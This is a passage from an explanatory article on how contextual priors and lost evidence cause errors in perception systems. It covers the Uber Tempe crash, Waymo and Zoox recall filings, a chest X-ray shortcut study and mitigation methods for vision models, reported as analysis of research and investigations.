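| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
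| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second before sounding an alarm and planning a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

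### What the software expected

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and its goal, which depended on its label and location. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross by measuring their movement, but only while it continued to label them a pedestrian, a label it never gave Herzberg.

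A goal works like a contextual prior, except that it concerns what an object will do instead of what it is. An object's tracking history should correct this prior when someone does something unusual. But the software discarded that history every time it reclassified an object, and it reclassified Herzberg repeatedly.

At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres per second, a person moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is easy to mistake for measurement error. In the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency, the same person would walk about six metres. The full record of Herzberg's positions would have made it obvious that she was crossing the road, but after each change of label the software had only a fragment of it.

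Immediately after a change of label, the software usually had only one position for her and no speed, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software combined the short new history with the goal and predicted that she would follow the left lane. In both cases, it did not predict that she would be in front of the car until she was already there.

In the weighted version of Bayes' rule, this looks more like omitted evidence than an overweighted prior, because the software did not use several seconds of movement that the sensors had recorded. But the goals probably mattered too, because at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the software had a little history and still predicted that she would follow the lane. The NTSB's reports don't give the weights, so we can't tell how much history would have been needed to outweigh a goal.

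The software's assumptions also did not match conditions on the road. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to prepare for jaywalkers. The company's staff therefore knew about the risk, but its software had no goal for jaywalkers, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not managed the risk adequately.

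### Why the car did not brake

Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because the software sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to make extreme manoeuvres in response. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was expected to take over if the danger was real. The software did not warn the operator that the delay had begun.

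With this braking rule, Uber was trying to avoid false alarms and relying on a person to prevent misses. It had some reason to worry about sudden braking. Before the Tempe crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not report whether sudden braking contributed to any of them.

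Besides the delay, Uber had limited the car's braking to about three-quarters of what it could achieve on that road, and had capped how quickly the braking could build up. If the software could not avoid a collision within these limits, it would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Because of these limits, removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The software had lost most of its chance to avoid her during the four seconds before it recognised the emergency.

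The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software switched this system off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

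The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. But in a closed-track test with a moving dummy and a bicycle, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. So the car could probably have prevented Herzberg's death, even though the situation was rare.

### How much do expectations explain?

The Uber car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe followed rules about goals, crosswalks and tracking history that Uber's engineers had designed. The crash therefore does not show that a neural network learned from its training images that people don't appear in the middle of a road.

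It is less clear whether Herzberg's location also affected how the software labeled her. Both NTSB reports state that because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Read literally, this means that the scene affected the classification. But neither report explains how, and the NTSB's later analysis treats identifying pedestrians and predicting their paths as separate abilities. A person walking beside a bicycle at night may simply be hard to classify.

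The unstable labels mattered at least as much as the missing goal. The crash required both a weakness in classification and a design that discarded Herzberg's movement history each time her label changed. The software could have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, and the label changes would have done less damage if it had kept her history.

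After the crash, Uber changed several of these features. The new software could allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and it kept an object's history when the label changed. Uber also removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. When Uber tested the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, correctly predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

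This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information. However, Uber ran the simulation itself. It also made all the changes at once, along with others, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible. The new software also labelled her correctly, which by itself could have removed much of the problem.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone at the bottom of the centre console, and spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. The last of these glances began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it.

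The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. This estimate is based on sight lines and braking distances, but people can miss unexpected things they look at directly, as the radiologists did with the gorilla. The operator, however, was barely looking at the road, so a prior against pedestrians isn't needed to explain the miss.

The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The record supports the conclusion that expectations about where people cross helped to delay the software's response, and that none of the other safeguards made up for the delay. It does not support the broader claim that a contextual prior caused the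 crash.

### Closed freeways

Companies that operate driverless cars in the US must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. These filings are much shorter than NTSB investigation reports. They describe what went wrong but usually contain little about what the software detected or predicted.

In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In six, in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs. In the other seven, all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

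Waymo says the software may not have recognised the construction zone, may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

A strong contextual prior could produce the first kind of error. Freeway ramps are nearly always open, so a system trained on ordinary driving might need unusually clear evidence to conclude that one is closed. But the system could also make this error if it had seen too few closure signs to recognise them, or if it read the sign but failed to connect it with the ramp. The filing does not distinguish between these possibilities.

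Under the second explanation, a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them because its software rated another hazard as worse. The error would be in how the software compares hazards, and better recognition of cones would not correct it.

In its descriptions of the individual events, Waymo attributes the six in Phoenix to cars that did not recognise the closure signs, but gives both explanations for the seven in the Bay Area. To address both problems, the new software is better at recognising construction zones and gives them more priority over other hazards.

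The new software also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which fits the braking rule. Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures in advance. If the software already has a ramp listed as closed tonight, the closure is no longer improbable, and the sign is needed only to confirm it.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. This may be because several cars running the same software encountered the same closures. Cars with identical software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas a human driver may correctly read a confusing row of cones that the previous driver misread. The number of events is therefore a poor measure of how many different situations the software misread.

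### A fire scene hidden by smoke

Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled the software on 105 cars in July 2026 because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes one event on 20 June, which Quartz (2026) places in Las Vegas. A car with no passengers drove into an active fire scene hidden by smoke, with no traffic cones around it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote worker then guided it back out, and emergency crews put cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt.

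This event was rare, and the local evidence was poor because smoke hid the fire scene. Even a system with a perfectly accurate prior might have failed to detect the fire crews.

But heavy smoke also makes it more likely that there is a fire ahead, along with people, hoses and fire engines. A driver who used this context well would slow down before seeing any of them. The Zoox car may therefore have relied on the surrounding scene too little rather than too much. It is unclear from the filing whether the software failed to detect the smoke or detected it but didn't treat it as a warning.

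The form's field for the cause of a defect is blank in both filings. It is also blank in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a recall from May that followed a car's encounter with an impassable flooded road. This may reflect how companies complete the current version of the form, so it isn't evidence that they were hiding something. Without a stated cause, any link between these recalls and contextual priors is an inference.

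In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to a defect that arose when a vehicle edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. At speeds above 40 mph, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would keep going, and plan its path accordingly. It might then be unable to react in time.

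This is the clearest case here of a company attributing a dangerous mistake to misplaced confidence. The robotaxi wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would enter its lane, while Uber's software in Tempe had wrongly predicted that Herzberg would stay out of its lane. The filing does not give the prediction's confidence level or cause. The software may have based the prediction on the driveway, or relied too much on the vehicle's recent movement.

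### Are emergency scenes rare?

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of these cars interfering with police and other emergency workers (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. In *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), Axios interpreted the letter as aimed at Waymo, which had been involved in several of the widely reported incidents.

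The letter doesn't give the number of incidents or a technical cause. It calls the failures a "functional insufficiency", meaning the system can't do something it needs to do. This could describe a car that doesn't detect a flare, detects it but doesn't interpret it correctly, or interprets it correctly but responds wrongly.

Morrison also wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Whether they are rare depends on whether we count encounters for one driver or for a whole fleet. Suppose a car meets a particular kind of emergency scene once every million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would expect to meet it once in a century. A fleet that drives 270 million miles, about as far as Waymo's had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, would meet it 270 times.

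A scene can therefore matter even if it makes up a tiny share of the driving data. But when a model is trained for average performance, 270 scenes in 270 million miles will have almost no influence unless the developer gives them extra weight.

### Driverless cars still crash less often

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. It reported 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference was 841 crashes, which implies about 185 instead of roughly 1,030. It also reported 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

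A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers only in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

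These comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do in the places where they operate. They are much weaker evidence of how the cars handle rare scenes. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles in both ordinary and unusual scenes, while a driverless fleet has 1.2 in ordinary scenes but 40 in unusual ones, which make up 0.1% of its miles. The fleet's overall rate would be about 1.24, 69% below the human rate, even though it crashes ten times as often as human drivers in unusual scenes.

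These figures are invented, and nothing shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers in such scenes. To find out, researchers would also need to know how often people drive into closed lanes or block ambulances. People do both, but neither the recall filings nor NHTSA's letter compares their rate with Waymo's.

Crash statistics also leave out some harm. A car that delays an ambulance may contribute to a death without hitting anything. Waymo's filing about the freeway closures mentions no collisions, so all 13 events could have occurred without affecting the crash rate.

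Waymo says its human benchmark is for surface streets, so its figures don't show how well the cars handle closed freeways. The insurance institute's data end in 2024, so they don't cover the 2026 events. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also consider it a limitation that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Even 270 million miles is too few to measure the rarest dangers precisely. If one kind of failure killed someone once every 100 million miles on average, the expected number of deaths over 270 million miles would be 2.7, but there would be about a 7% chance of none. A fleet can therefore have a good overall record and still have a serious weakness that has not yet caused a crash.

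### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In medicine, researchers can sometimes test for misleading context more directly, by going back to the images and looking for it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) did this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, which studied a network trained to detect several conditions from chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

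A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space around it. Doctors often treat this by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray, often more clearly than the thin line that marks the edge of the lung. But a patient with a drain has usually already been diagnosed.

A radiologist checked the test images for drains and found them in about 80% of the cases of collapsed lung. The researchers then compared the network's AUC on cases with and without drains. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

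The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, so it ranked a pair of X-rays in the wrong order about 6% of the time when the patient had a drain and 23% of the time when the patient did not. The overall figure concealed that the network did worst on the patients who most needed someone to notice their collapsed lung.

The gap in AUC does not prove that the network was relying on the drains. Untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see, so a system that ignored drains could also do worse on them. A stronger test would compare X-rays that differ only in whether the drain is visible. Still, training a network only to match the labels favours the use of such a conspicuous clue, just as the classifiers used grass to recognise cows.

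The drain is scene context because it is not part of the lung the network is supposed to assess. In a hospital's archive, it is a good clue, because patients with a drain are much more likely to have a collapsed lung. A network that used it could have weighted it correctly for its training images. But when doctors use the network to find untreated collapses, the clue is missing from the cases that matter most.

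Later work suggests that networks can use other information outside the lungs. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget and colleagues hid parts of chest X-rays and tested whether networks could still classify them. Networks trained on complete X-rays performed better with the clinically relevant region hidden than with only that region visible.

This result is more extreme than the one for chest drains, but it is similarly ambiguous. Areas outside the lungs can contain real signs of disease as well as tubes and other traces of treatment, and the shape of a covered area can also be informative. The experiment shows that a network can classify X-rays without the region a doctor would examine, but it doesn't show which clues the network uses instead.

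## Ways to reduce the errors and what they cost

Better cameras can reduce errors caused by weak visual evidence, but they help less when the model relies too heavily on what it expects in a scene or fails to use evidence in the image. Developers can address those problems by training the model differently, changing how it produces an answer, or redesigning the rest of the system. The usual drawbacks are more false alarms or worse recognition of objects that are hard to see.

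### Training on unlikely combinations

Showing a classifier cows on other backgrounds is one way to stop it from relying on grass to recognise them. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) do this in *ForAug* with a program that cuts the labelled object out of each ImageNet photograph and fills in the hole, leaving a background without the object. During training, the program pastes each object onto a random background, varying the object's size and position.

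The benefit depends on how much developers already alter the training pictures. When they made only simple changes, such as cropping and flipping, the method raised a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% to 75.5%. When they made much heavier alterations, two of three transformers gained nothing. The method also narrowed the accuracy gap between pictures with usual and unusual backgrounds. Preparing the pictures took just under 30 hours on one server, about twice as long as training a mid-sized model.

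The recombined pictures worked best alongside the originals. A small transformer reached 68.7% after training only on recombined pictures, 79.1% after training only on the originals and 81.2% after training on both. Recombined pictures look less natural, which could explain part of the difference, but the original backgrounds are also useful clues in ordinary photographs.

An older approach, group-robust training, keeps the pictures and changes the loss. Developers sort the training examples into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and train the network to do as well as possible on its worst group:

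ordinary loss = average loss over all examples

worst-group loss = highest average loss of any group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on Waterbirds, a collection of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. These are the results for ResNet-50:

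| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group loss | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group loss, large parameters penalised | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group loss, training stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The last two versions stop the network from memorising its training pictures. A network that has memorised them all has almost no loss in any group, so training it to reduce the worst-group loss changes little.

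The earlier example, with a train in a hundred offices and none in a million others, shows how this training can increase the total number of mistakes. A system that answers "train" whenever it detects a train-like patch misses 10% of the trains and raises a false alarm in 0.09% of the other offices, so its worst-group error is 10%. A system that never answers "train" has a worst-group error of 100%. The first system is better by that measure, although it makes 910 mistakes and the second makes only 100. The trade is worthwhile if a miss is more than ten times as harmful as a false alarm. A developer whose model gives calibrated probabilities could make the same trade without retraining, by lowering the threshold for "train".

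Group-robust training also requires someone to label the group of every training picture. And it can't help with a group that is missing from the training pictures, as trains in offices might be.

### Fine-tuning vision-language models

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions made in the same way as ORIC's but from different photographs. For each question, the model wrote eight answers with its reasoning. Training then made the answers that earned more than the group's average reward more likely, and the others less likely. These are the results on ORIC:

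| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Present objects found | Absent objects rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.6% | 84.7% | 79.6 |
| Original, told to reason step by step | 74.7% | 82.3% | 78.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.9% | 89.8% | 82.8 |

Fine-tuning removed about a third of the false alarms but only about 5% of the misses. It therefore did little for cases like the train in the office. The reward counted both kinds of error equally, so training did not specifically target misses.

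Lowering the threshold for "yes" could probably have turned some of this improvement into fewer misses. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, the fine-tuned model could have found about 83% of the objects that were present while keeping the original false-alarm rate of 15%. Li and colleagues did not test this.

The scene points towards the wrong answer in these training questions, but the model probably did not just learn to answer against the scene. That would have made it worse in ordinary scenes, whereas its F1 score also rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on part of AMBER, a benchmark whose objects fit their surroundings.

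Singla, Garg and colleagues (*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, 2026) used a similar method to make a model rely less on the wording of a question. They wrote questions that models could rarely answer without the picture and used them to train four versions of Qwen3.5-4B. On 200 questions from other sources, the original model scored 40.9% and the trained versions 48.6% to 58.4%.

The study trained only the language model and left the image encoder unchanged, so the encoder must already have been supplying much of the information needed. This fits the idea that some errors occur because the language model doesn't use visual evidence it already has. However, the training could also have improved the model's reasoning, and the higher accuracy doesn't show that the original errors were guesses based on the text. The study also tested only one small model, and the assumptions it tested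 came from text instead of scenes.

### Cropping and zooming

Cropping an image to the object removes misleading surroundings and makes the object larger, so it can help both when context biases the model and when the visual evidence is weak. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most VLMs missed fewer unusual objects when shown only the object. But a crop of a five-legged dog still shows a dog, so cropping doesn't remove the model's prior that dogs have four legs.

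Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested whether closer views help with this second kind of prior. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, pairs normal pictures with counterfactual ones, including animals with extra wings, altered fashion logos and brain scans that combine two types of MRI image. They gave eight VLMs either a crop of the altered part or a panel that magnified it. The last column shows the change in accuracy with whichever view worked better for that model:

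| Model | Accuracy, normal pictures | Accuracy, altered pictures | Answers matching the prior, altered pictures | Change with closer view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +11.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +4.5 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | +0.5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | −1.4 points |
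| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | −2.2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | −5.2 points |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | −5.7 points |

Even with a crop, GPT-5 followed the prior in nearly half of its answers. Closer views helped most with altered everyday objects and MRI scans. They make details such as wings easier to see, but the model still has to count them, and even the better view lowered average accuracy on counting by 3.1 points.

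The prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, which probably made the prior harder to override. But the researchers placed the crops around the altered part, which a system in ordinary use would first have to find.

The model could instead check crops covering the whole picture, but this takes more computation and gives it more chances to be wrong. If each crop had an independent 1% chance of producing a false alarm, 16 crops would have about a 15% chance of producing at least one.

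Cropping also removes useful context, which helped people name objects in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. This loss probably matters most for small, blurred or partly hidden objects. A safer design would give the model both the crop and the full picture.

### Contrastive decoding

A VLM produces its answer by scoring each possible next word. In contrastive decoding, developers run the model once on the normal input and once on a degraded version, such as the same picture with noise added. They then combine the two scores for each word:

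new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × degraded score

The number α sets the strength of the correction and is often 1. The score from the degraded input is meant to reflect what the model would answer from its priors, so subtracting it should leave more of what came from the picture.

Suppose this worked perfectly for a yes-or-no question. The normal log-odds would be the prior plus the evidence, and the degraded log-odds would be the prior alone. With α = 1, the result would be the prior plus twice the evidence. Applied to the office train, again in powers of ten, this gives:

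| Case | Normal | With contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Overweighted prior, strong evidence | −6 + 5 = −1 | −6 + 10 = +4 |
| Correct prior, weak evidence | −4 + 3 = −1 | −4 + 6 = +2 |
| Unread evidence | −4 + 0 = −4 | −4 + 0 = −4 |

The method would correct an overweighted prior but would not help when the model misses evidence in the image. When the prior is correct and the evidence is weak, the method would raise an accurate 9% probability of a train to 99%. Ten of every eleven trains reported in such cases would be false alarms.

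Tests suggest that subtracting the scores for a noisy picture has a cruder effect in practice. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered "no" when shown noisy pictures, so the subtraction pushed it towards "yes" whether or not the object was there.

Contrastive decoding helped when the model had been answering "no" too often. On one set of POPE questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer, it raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, and contrastive decoding raised this to 63.3% but lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Telling the model to answer "yes" if possible produced comparable gains.

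In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models to see whether contrastive decoding made a larger correction when the object was absent. They compared pairs of "yes" answers, one wrong and one right. The version that adds noise to the picture pushed the wrong answer further towards "no" than the right one in 52.3% of pairs, barely better than chance. Two other versions did so in 64% and 69% of pairs, but one of these still pushed wrong answers towards "yes" on average.

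In image captioning, replacing the correction with random numbers of similar size worked at least as well. Most of the improvement came from an accompanying rule that discards improbable words and so makes the model choose its most probable word more often.

Researchers are still developing new versions, such as the one in *Mask What Matters* (2026), which these tests did not cover. The older versions might help models miss fewer out-of-place objects, since they push models towards "yes". But lowering the threshold for "yes" would do this more directly, without running the model a second time.

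A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, and Grounding DINO had many on ORIC. Its d′ there works out to about 1.5, compared with 1.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B before fine-tuning. The detector therefore reported objects more readily but was no better at telling present objects from absent ones.

### Asking the model to look again

Reasoning models often write that they will check the picture again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers had a model reason about a picture, then swapped the picture for a similar one with a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. A model that checked should have detected the change.

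The test used 800 pairs of pictures, mostly mathematics problems and diagrams. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it started with the new picture, but 34.1% when the new picture replaced an earlier one. The Instruct version, which does not produce long reasoning by default, fell from 81.1% to 61.3%. Models did worse when they kept more of their earlier reasoning.

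The models could still use the new image. When the user sent a new message telling the Thinking version to look again, it recovered to 85.4%. The user's instruction increased attention to the image much more than the model's own sentence did. In a smaller Thinking model, doubling the attention weights on the image raised post-swap accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, so weak attention caused at least some of the failures.

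Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, found a similar problem without swapping pictures. They began the reasoning of ten open models with one false statement about the picture. On natural-scene questions that the models could answer unaided, the models recovered from the false statement only 50% of the time, while accuracy after an irrelevant statement was 94%. When the evidence was text, they recovered 86% of the time. So if a model starts by wrongly writing that an office contains only desks and computers, further reasoning may not correct the mistake.

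However, asking models to double-check their answers about altered pictures barely helped in tests by Vo and colleagues. Such requests probably worked better for Shi and colleagues because they used pictures the models could usually read correctly, so only the earlier reasoning was causing the errors. A model that answers "four" when shown a five-legged dog, because it expects dogs to have four legs, will probably give the same answer on a second look.

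Longer reasoning can still help a model reach the right answer the first time, as it seemed to in CDH-Bench. But a second check probably works better if the model is asked the question again without seeing its earlier reasoning. This requires another run of the model. It can correct a mistake carried over from the earlier reasoning, but not one that the model makes every time it sees the picture.

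### Learning the scene separately

People often see roads without cars, so they can learn what a road looks like separately from what a car looks like. Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, tried to give networks the same kind of knowledge. They showed eleven people 650 scenes without cars or people, and asked how likely a car or a person was to appear in each scene, where it would be and how large. They then trained a model to predict these judgements from blurred scenes, and combined its predictions with the scores of two existing networks.

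In scenes like those the people had judged, this raised Faster R-CNN's accuracy from 82.4% to 86.2% for cars and from 80.6% to 82.0% for people. Across a wider range of scenes, the gain was only about one percentage point. The combined system accepted weak evidence of a car in likely scenes, which helped it find small, hard-to-see cars. It also rejected strong evidence of a car in unlikely scenes, such as box-like shapes at a bar counter.

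That second change would probably make the system miss a real car in a bar. Katti and colleagues did not test out-of-place objects, but their method gives the scene more influence, so it compensates for weak evidence about the object and does not correct a model that already relies too much on the scene. Separating the scene from the object does not prevent these errors by itself either. CRTNet also made a prediction from the object alone, yet incongruent scenes still misled it.

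Developers can inspect a separate prior and change its influence without retraining the rest of the system. They could, for example, let the scene raise an object's score but never lower it. The scene would then still help with small or blurred cars without suppressing a car in a bar. However, the false alarms that the scene had previously removed, including the box-like shapes, would return.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

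Software can use lidar's distance measurements to treat anything that rises above the road as an obstacle, whether it is a cow, a sofa or a person. Assumptions about which objects belong on a road then have no effect on detection. Unlike anomaly segmentation, this method can also detect familiar things in unlikely places, such as a person lying on a motorway.

The Tempe crash showed that detection alone is not enough. A car also has to track an object it can't name and predict its path without relying on a label.

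The main drawback is again false alarms. Steam or an empty plastic bag can look like a solid obstacle if the software uses only shape and position. The software can also miss dangers that don't rise above the road, such as a hole or floodwater that looks as flat as dry road.

A label can help with both problems. The car can use it to recognize that a bag is harmless, or that a child beside the road, unlike a post, may run out. But if a label can cancel braking, a wrong one can bring back the original error. The software should therefore require much stronger evidence to dismiss an obstacle as a bag than to slow down for a possible child.
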